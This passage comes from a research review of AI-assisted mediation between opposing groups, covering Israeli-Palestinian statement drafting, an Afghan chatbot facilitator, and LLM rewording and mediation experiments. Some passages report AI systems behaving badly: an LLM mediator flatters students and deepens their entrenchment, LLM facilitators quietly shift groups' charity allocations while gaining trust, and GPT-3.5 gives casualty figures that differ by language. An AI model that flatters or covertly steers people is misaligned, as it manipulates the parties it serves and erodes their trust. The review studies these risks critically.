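Israeli Jews made up 109 of the 138 people in the joint round, so a simple count of supporters would have favoured the statements they liked. Konya and colleagues instead used bridging-based ranking, which orders statements by how well they do on every side of a divide. Their main formula gives each statement the approval rate of the group that likes it least:

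a_min(s, 𝒢) = min { a(s, G) : G ∈ 𝒢 }

Here s is a statement, 𝒢 is the set of groups, and a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with the statement. Suppose that 100 people vote on two statements, X and Y, with these invented results:

| Group | Members | Agree with X | Agree with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews | 70 | 63 (90%) | 49 (70%) |
| Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | 20 | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
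| Palestinian citizens of Israel | 10 | 6 (60%) | 7 (70%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 77 (77%) | 72 (72%) |
| Score (lowest group) | | 40% | 70% |

X has five more supporters than Y, but Y ranks first because its score is 70 per cent and X's is 40. If another thousand Israeli Jews joined and 90 per cent of them backed X, X's total support would rise but its score would stay at 40 per cent.

Since the score depends entirely on one group, a mistake about that group can eliminate a good statement. The risk was real here, because the algorithm had predicted many of the votes and some of the groups were small. Konya and colleagues therefore made a second list with the method behind Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows a note on a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The method breaks each vote into parts:

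v(s, p) ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

The vote v is 1 if person p agrees with statement s and −1 if not. μ is the general tendency to agree, and i_p is how readily person p agrees. The algorithm also finds the main line of disagreement in the votes and gives each person and statement a position on it, f_p and f_s. The product of these positions is positive when the person and the statement are on the same side. The remaining term, i_s, is the statement's appeal regardless of side. The organisers looked for statements with a high i_s and an f_s close to zero, and kept any statement that qualified under either method. An advantage of Community Notes is that nobody has to decide in advance which groups matter, but the line of disagreement it finds may not be the one that organisers care about.

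### The ten statements

Participants addressed five statements to world leaders and five to residents of the region. The table gives a shortened version of each statement and the agreement rate in the group that agreed least.

| Statement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|
| *To world leaders* | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise the trauma of both sides | 93% |
| Create an international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% |
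| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 90% |
| *To residents* | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 92% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 84% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Form a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

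The demand for a ceasefire and hostage release was clearly the most important of the five demands to leaders. Konya and colleagues gave a statement one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on, then averaged the points, weighting every group equally. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88 out of 1, and the other four scored between 0.27 and 0.33. The order of those four depended on the counting method. Recognition of trauma came last on points but second under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places.

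Konya and colleagues point out that citizens' assemblies usually give their recommendations between 60 and 95 per cent support. This comparison makes the process look somewhat better than it should, because citizens' assemblies normally recruit a cross-section of the public, while all the participants in this process already worked for peace.

The percentages also come from far fewer than 138 people. Many who joined the dialogue did not reach the final vote:

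| Stage of the joint round | Israeli Jews | Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | Palestinian citizens of Israel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the dialogue | 140 | 29 | 21 | 190 |
| Answered the same open question | 109 | 17 | 12 | 138 |
| Continued to the last question | 92 | 13 | 10 | 115 |
| Voted on all ten statements | 50 | 14 | 7 | 71 |

The group of Palestinian citizens of Israel had seven voters, so a single "neutral" vote would have lowered its rate of agreement to 86 per cent. Nine statements had at least 90 per cent support in every group, which means these seven voters must have agreed unanimously with all nine.

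Palestinians tended to leave early. Among Palestinians, 42 per cent fewer people answered the same question than joined, compared with 22 per cent fewer among Israeli Jews. Between that question and the vote, the loss was greater among Israeli Jews. The organisers could not follow individuals from one stage to the next, so they cannot say who left or why. If people who disliked the dialogue were less likely to come back and vote, the agreement rates are too high.

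Konya and colleagues left out each side's separate figures so that nobody could use them to sow division, and they published only statements that participants had intended for the outside world. This was a sensible precaution, but it means readers can't tell how many proposals failed. ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) describes some disagreements. Jewish participants emphasized building relationships and addressing trauma more, while Palestinians were more concerned with justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Participants also disagreed on strategy, with 53 per cent preferring to pressure leaders and 42 per cent preferring to build public support first.

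### The convener's part in winning acceptance

People in a conflict can rarely inspect a mediation system themselves, so they rely on whoever invites them to use it. ALLMEP had worked with many of these organisations for years and could vouch for the platform. It was a go-between with governments, so it could promise that somebody would deliver the demands. The team also held question sessions for people with doubts about the AI. Most questions were about the predicted votes and how well the model handled Hebrew and Arabic. One of ALLMEP's leaders had been unsure beforehand whether AI could reflect the region's political realities.

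A trusted convener also has a lot of influence over the result. Konya and colleagues considered what ALLMEP and its members could use when choosing which topics to report, and ALLMEP staff were among the hand-picked experts who checked the model's work. At least two of the five demands to leaders, for a role for civil society and for an international fund, matched the network's existing aims. ALLMEP had been campaigning for the fund since 2009, according to the PR Newswire press release *G7 Leaders Confront Middle East Crisis with Joint Israeli-Palestinian Proposals in Hand* (2026). Participants may well have believed in both demands, but a sceptic could reasonably say that the process had reproduced the network's own views.

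ALLMEP's support therefore makes it hard to tell how much people trusted the model. The invitation mentioned an "AI-based tool", but the organisers discussed language models only in the optional sessions, so some participants may not have known that one drafted the statements. Konya and colleagues report that some people thought the model more impartial than a person, while others remained sceptical. They did not publish fairness ratings or measure whether anyone's views had changed, though the ranking was meant to find ideas that already had support on every side.

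### Language, safety and unequal power

Participants needed to use their own languages, both to express themselves fully and because the choice of language is political. The team tested several versions of the drafting system, with instructions and examples either in English or translated. Native speakers who did not know which version had written each statement always preferred those written with instructions in their own language.

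*Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) cites research by Steinert and Kazenwadel on GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. When asked about Israeli airstrikes, GPT-3.5 gave casualty figures that were on average 34 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic.

Human reviewers could check the final statements, but not the machine translations that participants read during the live dialogue. Even the final versions differ a little between languages. The English and Arabic statements on the occupation use the verb "demand", while the Hebrew uses the milder "call for". In the statement on violence, the Hebrew refers to "every form of violence", while the English and Arabic refer only to violence. These differences probably didn't affect the vote much, but if a peace treaty had similar differences, each side could later insist on its own version.

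Anonymity made participation safer, especially for Palestinians, who can face political and social consequences for working with Israelis. One participant felt able to "share openly, without fear of being judged". Anonymity also hid which side an idea came from, which should have reduced reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount a proposal because the other side made it. However, the wording may sometimes have revealed the author's side.

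But some participants were dissatisfied with typing anonymously. One wanted people to "see each other's faces", and others complained that they had too little time to think. Wählisch and Kufus, who have both worked on digital dialogues for peace organisations, argue that many such dialogues exist mainly to build trust and mutual recognition, and that automating or speeding up that process undermines it. A set of agreed statements is a poor measure of such a dialogue's success.

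The organisers tried to compensate for the inequality between the sides. They asked Israeli Jews to go first, gave each group equal weight in the scores, and had Israelis and Palestinians jointly review the questions, the draft statements and the final results. They also included Israelis and Palestinians on the technical team, most of whose members were in the United States and Britain.

These measures gave Palestinians strong protection against statements they disliked, but less influence over which ideas came up. Israeli Jews were 79 per cent of those who answered the same open question, so they probably wrote most of the answers the model worked from. A ranking cannot add ideas that a small group had no time to write. Equal weight in a vote also does not change the inequality outside it, where one side has a state and an army.

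Participants controlled the text mainly through the final vote. Konya and colleagues assumed that the model, the translations and the predicted votes would all contain errors, and relied on the vote to catch any statement that misrepresented a group. The vote was a good safeguard for the statements themselves. ALLMEP then put the five demands into a letter from "a united body of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders" and added an appeal to break the cycle of violence. Konya and colleagues report votes on the demands but none on the letter.

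### Whether agreement survives detail

People usually agree more easily on vague statements. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging-based ranking may favour bland statements for this reason, and they would like an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is. The most popular statement recognised both peoples' right to self-determination but did not mention borders, Jerusalem or refugees. The demand to end the occupation was more pointed but left open which territory counts as occupied.

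Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, examined eight clauses, including a freeze on settlement building, a Palestinian state with land swaps, and Jerusalem as a joint capital. They used an earlier survey in which 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians ranked possible peace agreements made up of these clauses. In the combined sample, a majority preferred 56 of the 64 agreements to the status quo, but a combined majority can hide one side's opposition. If 80 per cent of Israelis and 25 per cent of Palestinians prefer an agreement, it has a combined majority of 52.5 per cent, while bridging-based ranking would score it at 25.

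Cavatorta and Rago also had a language model search published opinion polls for reasons to support or oppose each clause, then checked the results by hand. Of the 14 reasons it found among Israelis, 12 opposed a change, while 11 of the 15 among Palestinians favoured one. The only one of the eight changes that both sides endorsed was unrestricted access to holy sites. The search covered just seven reports, so the results are rough, but they suggest that ordinary Israelis and Palestinians would agree on much less once the terms were specific.

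### The wider public and later rounds

Konya and colleagues say that their participants do not represent Israelis and Palestinians in general. Recruiting more volunteers from the same organisations would not solve this problem, because people who distrust peacebuilding would still be missing. There was also no nationally representative online panel for the West Bank and Gaza at the time of the study.

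ALLMEP has since extended the project, which it calls AI Pulse. ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* describes a digital dialogue and poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders in June 2025, and several studies of the general public that year. ALLMEP's *It's Time 2026* (2026) reports polling from April 2026 in which 74 per cent of Israelis supported or would accept a regional agreement that included a Palestinian state, and 81 per cent of Palestinians could accept one.

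Other polls are less encouraging. Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026) found in July that only 29 per cent of Israel's Jewish public supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton SPIA Event Dissects New Polling Data on Palestinian Attitudes* reports that 59 per cent of Palestinians preferred a two-state solution, but 94 per cent of those in the West Bank opposed normal relations between Arab states and Israel. The polls do not necessarily contradict one another, because people may reject normalisation by itself but accept it in exchange for a state, and "would accept" is a much weaker commitment than "support". But they show how much a reported consensus can depend on the question, which the convener helped to choose in the 2024 process.

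One of the 2024 demands is now closer to being met. In June 2026, Britain, Australia and Canada announced that they would establish a fund for peacebuilding between Israelis and Palestinians (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on the launch of the International Peace Fund*, 2026). Little of the credit belongs to the AI-assisted process, because ALLMEP had campaigned for such a fund for 17 years.

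That same month, 150 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders met diplomats in Paris and drew up recommendations in five working groups. AI Pulse polling informed the recommendations, but the participants developed them face to face. ALLMEP still hopes to hold cross-border dialogues between members of the public. These would be a much harder test of whether people accept the process, because the participants would not already have chosen to work with the other side.

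## A discussion agent among Afghan ethnic groups

*E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) describes online policy discussions among 128 Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras in May and June 2022. The researchers recruited these members of hostile groups through an online job portal, whereas the Israelis and Palestinians who agreed on joint statements in 2024 had already chosen to work for peace. The participants talked in small groups, most of which had a chatbot as facilitator. The chatbot only posted questions to move the discussion along, which is less than a mediator does, since it proposed no terms and wrote no joint statement.

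Pashtuns have dominated Afghan politics for most of the period since 1747, and an Afghan ruler killed and expelled Hazaras as early as the 1880s. The Taliban, who are mostly Pashtun, retook power in August 2021, nine months before the experiment. After the takeover, killings of people from other ethnic groups and evictions of Hazaras became widespread.

### The contact hypothesis

The experiment rests on the contact hypothesis, the idea that people become less prejudiced against another group when they meet its members under favourable conditions. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed it in 1954, after early studies of desegregated housing and workplaces in the United States. He worried that some contact would merely confirm the existing hierarchy, so he named four conditions: the groups should have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support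 of authorities, law or custom.

In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that contact between groups was usually associated with less prejudice, even where Allport's conditions were missing. Lowe (2025) reports in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* that the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which is close to a medium effect. But 95 per cent of those studies had not assigned contact at random, and less prejudiced people may be more likely to seek it out. In *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) found only 27 experiments that assigned contact randomly and measured the results at least a day after it began. In one of them, Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria took computer classes together for 16 weeks without becoming less prejudiced.

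Lowe included only experiments whose researchers had publicly registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. Across 41 of these, the average effect of contact alone was 0.08 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to raising the share of "yes" answers to a question from 50 to 54 per cent. Face-to-face experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions showed no larger effects than the rest. Contact also improved people's views of the individuals they had met more than their views of the whole group. Online contact had noticeably larger effects, but only seven of the 41 experiments used it.

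Sahab and colleagues cite an earlier Afghan experiment, by Luke Condra and Sera Linardi, as evidence that unsupervised contact between ethnic groups may also increase anxiety and stereotyping. Sahab's team wanted someone to guide the discussion, but as they explain in a post for Springer Nature Communities, *Unveiling the Power of AI*, it is extremely difficult in such a conflict to find human go-betweens whom both groups trust, so they used a chatbot.

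### How D-Agree works

D-Agree is an online discussion platform with an optional automated facilitator, which its makers call an agent. It organises discussions using the Issue-Based Information System, a scheme from 1970. In this scheme, an issue is a question that needs an answer, an idea is a possible answer, and an argument is a reason for or against an idea.

The agent arranges the participants' comments in a tree, with each reply attached to the comment it answers. A small neural network then labels the parts of the tree as issues, ideas, pros or cons. The agent picks some of these parts and posts a suitable question under each, about one for every three comments from participants.

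Suppose someone asks how a diverse society can promote cultural understanding. The software labels this question an issue. When a second person suggests exchange programmes, it labels the suggestion an idea and links it to the issue. Its rules may then trigger the question "What are the merits of this idea?" If a third person replies that exchanges help students appreciate other cultures, the software stores that reply as a pro.

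The researchers tried three versions of the agent. The first responded to every type of comment. The second responded to ideas, pros, and cons, encouraging people to raise issues about them. The third responded only to issues, asking for ideas.

A present-day LLM composes its replies freely and can summarise an argument, suggest a compromise or object to an insult. D-Agree's neural network only sorts comments, and fixed rules determine what the agent posts. The agent therefore has little room to introduce opinions, and anyone can check its stock messages in advance. It could still favour one side, for instance if the network recognised ideas more reliably in one group's English and the agent therefore asked that group more follow-up questions. Sahab and colleagues acknowledge that the agent does not recognise prejudiced content. In principle, it could respond to a proposal to expel an ethnic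 group by asking about the proposal's merits.

LLM facilitators carry a different risk, that of steering the group's decision. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real money among charities. The LLMs did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants still preferred having a facilitator to having none. D-Agree's results are therefore weak evidence of how an LLM would behave in the same role, or of whether participants would notice if it steered them.

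The Afghan team has since used OpenAI's GPT-4 to facilitate discussions among Afghan computer science students, as reported in *Assessment of the LLM-based Chatbots on Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Haqbeen, Sahab and Ito, 2025). GPT-4 could post 17 human-written messages unchanged or adapt them to the conversation. The study measured participation and learning rather than ethnic attitudes.

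### The experiment

The researchers started with 3,021 registrants and excluded those who lived outside Afghanistan, were not Pashtun, Tajik or Hazara, lacked the English the discussions required or had not completed the forms. To give participants equal status, they then kept only people aged 23 to 37 with a bachelor's or master's degree. They randomly selected 64 Pashtuns, 32 Tajiks and 32 Hazaras from the remaining 1,226. A quarter of those selected were women.

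Each discussion group had two Pashtuns and two non-Pashtuns, all of the same sex. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the three versions of the agent or to a comparison condition without an agent, with eight groups in each condition. In the main analysis, they combined the three versions and compared the 96 people who had an agent with the 32 who did not.

The groups first spent two hours writing a proposal about Afghan assets frozen abroad. Starting the next day, they had three days to draft a policy for improving informal settlements, and could log in whenever they liked. These tasks gave them a shared goal and a reason to cooperate. The researchers also switched off D-Agree's usual points and rankings, which would have made participants compete. They relied on the agent itself to provide the support of an authority, Allport's fourth condition. That is a loose reading,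 because Allport meant the backing of institutions, law or custom, and a chatbot that asks questions cannot enforce anything.

Participants answered the same questions before the discussions, after the two-hour session and after the three-day session. To measure prejudice, the researchers used a social distance scale from 1 to 7. Someone who would marry a member of the other group scores 1, someone who would accept one as a neighbour but no closer scores 3, and someone who would bar them from the country scores 7. To measure anxiety, the researchers asked participants to imagine being the only member of their ethnic group in a discussion and to rate their feelings from 1 to 5 on six pairs of words, such as "relaxed" and "nervous". The study's summary also mentions reduced hostility, which the researchers did not measure separately.

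### What changed

| Average score | Before | After two hours | After the three-day session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice, with agent | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.78 |
| Prejudice, without agent | 2.50 | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| Anxiety, with agent | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Anxiety, without agent | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

With the agent, prejudice fell by 0.26 points, equivalent to about one person in four moving one step on the scale, for example from accepting someone as a neighbour to accepting them as a close friend. The effect size was small (*d* = 0.22, here the average change divided by the spread of individual changes). Anxiety also fell, with a somewhat larger effect size (*d* = 0.38), mostly in the first two hours. Without the agent, neither score changed significantly. For both scores, the change over time differed significantly between the two conditions.

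However, about two-thirds of the difference in prejudice came from a 0.50-point rise in the comparison groups, rather than from improvement in the groups with the agent. This could mean that the agent prevented the harm that unsupervised contact can do. The rise could also be partly due to chance, because the comparison groups began with less prejudice. Part of any score is noise, so a group that happens to start low will often score higher at the next measurement. By the end, the two conditions differed by only 0.22 points on prejudice, which implies a *d* of about 0.15, and by 0.03 points on anxiety. Sahab and colleagues do not report an analysis that adjusts for starting scores, which would help to separate these explanations.

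The sample is also effectively smaller than 128, because people who talk for days affect one another's attitudes, yet the analysis treats all 128 as independent. The comparison condition had only eight groups, so one bad-tempered group of four could noticeably worsen its average. The researchers did not register their plans in advance because they were unsure whether they could work under the Taliban. That reason is understandable, but the study lacks the safeguard that Lowe required.

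Sahab and colleagues consider their effects comparable to those in earlier reviews of contact, but those reviews mostly compare people who had contact with people who had none. In this experiment everyone had contact and only the agent differed, so it tests whether a facilitator improves contact and cannot show whether contact is better than staying apart.

It is also unknown whether the improvement lasted. The reduction in anxiety held from the first session to the end of the second, days later, but the last survey came immediately after the discussions. The questions were a fairly demanding test of the short-term effect because they asked about the other ethnic group in general rather than the two people in the discussion.

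The researchers detected no difference in prejudice or anxiety between the three versions of the agent, though they had thought constantly raising issues might make matters worse. With 32 people per version, they could easily have missed a small difference. But if the result is right, the exact questions mattered less than having something to organise the discussion.

### What made the agent acceptable

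Participants were at least willing to work with the agent. The researchers told them about it by phone beforehand and labelled it "AI facilitator" on screen. All 128 appear in the results of the final survey, so it seems nobody dropped out, although the $30 payment gave them a reason to stay. In the three-day session, participants with the agent wrote about 1,910 words each, compared with 1,500 for those without it, but this may be only because the agent kept asking them questions.

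The study reports no measure of whether participants thought the agent was fair. The closest published result is about the format, with 90 of the 128 participants preferring the three-day discussion to the two-hour one. A fairness measure may not have been enough by itself, because Parisi and colleagues found in the LLM experiment that participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator was influencing the result.

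The Afghan experiment tested whether groups with an agent changed differently from groups with no facilitator, but not why. Three explanations are plausible, but all are conjecture.

Anonymity may have made people feel safe. The researchers hid names but displayed ethnicity, so a participant might appear as "Mr. B Hazara". Kyoto University's press release, *Don't matter if you're this or that* (2024), emphasises that the space was safe and private. Some Afghans had reason to want such a space. In a separate study in five cities, *Conversational AI as a Facilitator Improves Participant Engagement and Problem-Solving* (2024), Sahab, Haqbeen and Ito avoided collecting demographic details because the government had recently changed and the questions might have put people off. But participants in the main experiment were anonymous with or without the agent, so anonymity alone cannot explain why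 the two conditions differed, though it may have been necessary for either condition to work.

The agent also belonged to no ethnic group. Kyoto University describes it as neutral and says that impartial human staff are scarce. But the comparison groups had no facilitator, so the study could not show whether neutrality mattered. Testing that would have required a Pashtun, Tajik or Hazara facilitator, or a mixed team, to post the same questions. The researchers say they plan to compare the agent with human facilitators. Sahab, Haqbeen and Ito describe an earlier pilot in Nagoya, Japan, in which automated facilitators stimulated more participation than human ones, but that is not evidence about trust between ethnic groups. Using English may also have helped, because the Taliban promote Pashto over Dari and choosing either language could have looked partisan.

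Finally, people may have trusted a foreign university more than any Afghan institution. Participants knew which institution was behind the study, and Sahab and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the agent as its representative and therefore as an authority, though they say this needs further research. The team also included Afghans. Nobody tested how participants would have reacted to the same agent from the Taliban government, an American company or a Hazara charity. The university's involvement could also have inflated the results if participants felt observed and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

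In *GroupEnvoy*, a paper about a chatbot that speaks for the other side, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) treat one of these conjectures as a finding. They credit the Afghan agent's neutrality with easing concerns about bias, but the Afghan experiment did not measure such concerns.

The participants may also have been easier to reconcile than most Afghans. All had degrees, good English and internet access, and all had volunteered for a discussion. Before it began, their average prejudice score was close to the score for accepting a member of the other group as a neighbour, and their average anxiety was near the bottom of the scale. Most were not especially hostile, even though their groups were in violent conflict. The published results also combine the ethnic groups, so the averages would not show whether, for example, Pashtuns had warmed to the other side while Hazaras had not.

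## AI help inside live conversations between opponents

D-Agree could only post stock questions, but an LLM can suggest calmer wording before someone sends a message, help each person think an issue through before the discussion, or join the conversation as a mediator. *LLMediator* (2023), an early prototype for settling disputes online, used GPT-4 to suggest softer versions of angry messages, and its designers also considered letting it intervene on its own. The more a model writes for both parties to read, the more reason a suspicious party has to ask whether it favours the other side.

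### Suggesting a better wording

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested private rewording with 1,574 people who chatted online about US gun regulation in October 2022. Each pair matched someone who wanted stricter gun laws with someone who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In some pairs, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

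When that person wrote a message of more than four words, the software held it back and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point to show that the writer had understood it, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them, or send the original. The software did this every other turn, whatever the tone of the message. If someone wrote "More guns means more dead children", a suggestion might begin "I can see you care a lot about this issue" and then make the same point.

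Participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds. This rate is less certain than it looks, because the article also lists 899 original messages that were replaced by a suggestion, exactly half of 1,798.

The suggestions mainly helped the other person in the conversation. Partners of people who got at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on feeling understood and respected. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to give political opponents the same hearing one wants for oneself. The people with the assistant did not rate the conversation better, though their reciprocity rose by a similar amount. Neither group changed its views on gun policy more than people in ordinary chats did. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

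Argyle and colleagues find the lack of persuasion reassuring because it suggests that the assistant did not manipulate anyone. They also found that the accepted versions were more polite than the originals but covered the same topics. Comparing topics would not detect a suggestion that still discussed background checks but weakened the writer's argument about them.

In a later experiment, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) also found that people can argue better without changing their minds. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* used a language model to vary the political messages that people in the US and UK replied to. People were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to write a high-quality reply when the messages gave reasons, were respectful and showed willingness to compromise, but their political attitudes stayed the same.

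Private rewording has a drawback because the partner who feels understood is partly responding to a model's words. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people who wrote replies to harmful posts with AI help thought their messages were more effective but less authentic in tone. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) describes people who learned that a partner had used AI to write to them and then saw the whole exchange as inauthentic, although the effort reassured others. Someone in a bitter conflict might conclude that an opponent's respect had been fake. Giving both sides the assistant, and telling both about it, would reduce that risk but might reduce the benefit too.

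### Reflecting before the discussion

A chatbot can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three proposals: work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes; live facial recognition by the police; or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. In 303 of the groups, members held opposing views at the start.

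Everyone read a short factual briefing and then spent seven minutes talking to the chatbot, writing about the issue alone with the help of three questions, or watching an unrelated video. The groups then had ten minutes to discuss the proposal by text.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, instructed the chatbot to help people explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It could raise an opposing consideration, but they told it not to argue for or against the policy, praise anyone's position, or try to make anyone less extreme.

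The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme for rating political debate. It gives points for things like justifying a demand, taking counterarguments seriously and proposing a compromise, so a message consisting only of "I'm against it" scores low.

Groups whose members had used the chatbot scored higher than those who had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and those who had reflected alone (*d* = 0.27). The difference from the video groups means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Reflecting alone brought no detectable improvement over the video. The chatbot's advantage over the video was larger in groups that disagreed (*d* = 0.38) and close to zero in the others, but the latter estimate is imprecise because there were only 88 such groups.

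The same model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have favoured a style of argument that the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues repeated the scoring with another Google model and got similar group totals (a correlation of 0.88). They also had people score 108 messages. The total scores matched Gemma's fairly well (0.70), but the scores for respect towards the groups that a policy affects hardly matched (0.05), perhaps because most messages got the same score. That kind of respect would matter a great deal in a dispute between ethnic or national groups.

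The effect on attitudes was smaller and mostly temporary. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons than the others did (*d* of about 0.17), but afterwards the difference was no longer significant. The chatbot affected when people changed their minds. During the seven minutes, 30 per cent of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 per cent of those watching the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions in all three conditions had moved, on average, in the same direction and by about the same amount, which is some evidence that the chatbot did not steer people.

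One participant strongly opposed police facial recognition throughout. After the chatbot asked how a supporter might weigh public safety against privacy, this participant acknowledged in the group that the technology could help find missing people. A supporter might find this participant easier to talk to, even though neither had won the argument.

### Private preparation with a mediator

Human mediators often meet each party privately before a negotiation, a stage called pre-mediation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared professional mediators at this stage with a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each of 38 students imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests, and spent eight to ten minutes preparing with either the system or a professional mediator. The students did not go on to negotiate.

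Students rated their trust in the mediator on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. Trust rose from 2.80 to 3.47 for the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 for the human mediators. Both increases were statistically significant and nearly the same size, but with about 20 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference between them.

The AI may have earned some of that trust through flattery. Affirming remarks appeared in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent of human messages. After talking to it, students considered the disputed issues slightly more important than before (up 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a human considered them less important (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus interpret the increase as a sign of entrenchment.

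They then instructed the system to affirm less and to challenge vague answers, and tested it on 22 more students. Affirming remarks fell to 16.8 per cent of messages. Trust rose from 3.00 to 3.41, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. The sample was too small to show that less flattery caused less trust, but the possibility matters for caucus mediation, where a model could win each side's trust by agreeing with it in private. That would make both sides less willing to compromise, and the mediator would look insincere once they learned what it had told the other side.

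### A mediator that joins the dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch let the mediator write to both parties during the argument. They took their scenario from *KODIS* (2025), a collection of role-played disputes. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund, and each posts a bad review of the other. All 164 human disputants played the seller, and another 50 people served as mediators. GPT-4o always played the buyer, partly to ensure the seller faced enough anger to need a mediator.

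The AI mediator calmed the sellers somewhat. Another model rated the emotions in each message on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sellers' average negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages. Since mediators tend to step in when tempers are high, some cooling might happen anyway. To check this, Hale and Gratch had a model mark where it would have intervened in the unmediated disputes, and they found no significant fall at those points either. The emotion ratings are rough. They correlated moderately with people's judgments of anger (0.58) but barely for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), which also counted as negative emotions.

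Calmer sellers did not clearly reach more agreements:

| Condition | Settled | Walked away | Total | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 29 | 26 | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 27 | 32 | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 21 | 29 | 50 | 58.0% |

The AI condition had the lowest impasse rate, but differences at least this large would appear by chance about half the time (*p* = 0.53), and the human mediators were novices.

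The researchers then asked whether the mediators helped the parties find joint gains, meaning agreements that leave both sides better off because each gives way on what it cares about less. Before the dispute, sellers divided 100 points among the issues by importance. Suppose there are only two issues, and the buyer gives 80 points to getting a refund and 20 to keeping the bad review online, while the seller gives 30 to refusing the refund and 70 to having the review removed.

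| Agreement | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, review removed | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Full refund, review stays | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No refund, review removed | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| No refund, review stays | 20 | 30 | 50 |

By trading the refund for the review, both do well. If the seller had also given 80 points to the refund and 20 to the review, every agreement would be worth 100 joint points, and one side could gain only at the other's expense. Hale and Gratch measured the scope for such trades with this formula:

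Integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

Here b and s are the lists of points that the buyer and seller assign to each issue. The result is 0 when their priorities are identical and rises towards 1 as they diverge. It is about 0.39 for the buyer and seller in the table.

As integrative potential rose, the parties earned more joint points with the AI mediator relative to a human one. The trend narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), so it is suggestive at best. A plausible reason is that the AI proposed trades at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. However, both kinds of mediator could see each party's points, whereas real opponents may hide their priorities from a mediator they distrust. GPT-4o may also accept a sensible trade more readily than an angry customer would.

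Proposing trades also gives a mediator more influence over the terms than asking questions does. The parties still wrote their own messages and could refuse any deal, but a mediator that favoured one side could keep suggesting trades that suited that side.

An AI that speaks less might leave the parties more in control. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a language model develop its own rules for facilitating three-person discussions and negotiations. It then spoke about 25 per cent less often than models given instructions the researchers had written for each task. Participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking, and productivity did not fall. But the researchers compared groups from two separate rounds of the study, so differences between the participants may explain part of the result.

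### What participants knew and whether they judged the AI fair

| Study | Who controls the words | What participants knew about the AI | Closest measure of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | The assisted person chooses what to send | The assisted person saw a tutorial; the article mentions no notice to the partner | Feeling understood and respected by the partner |
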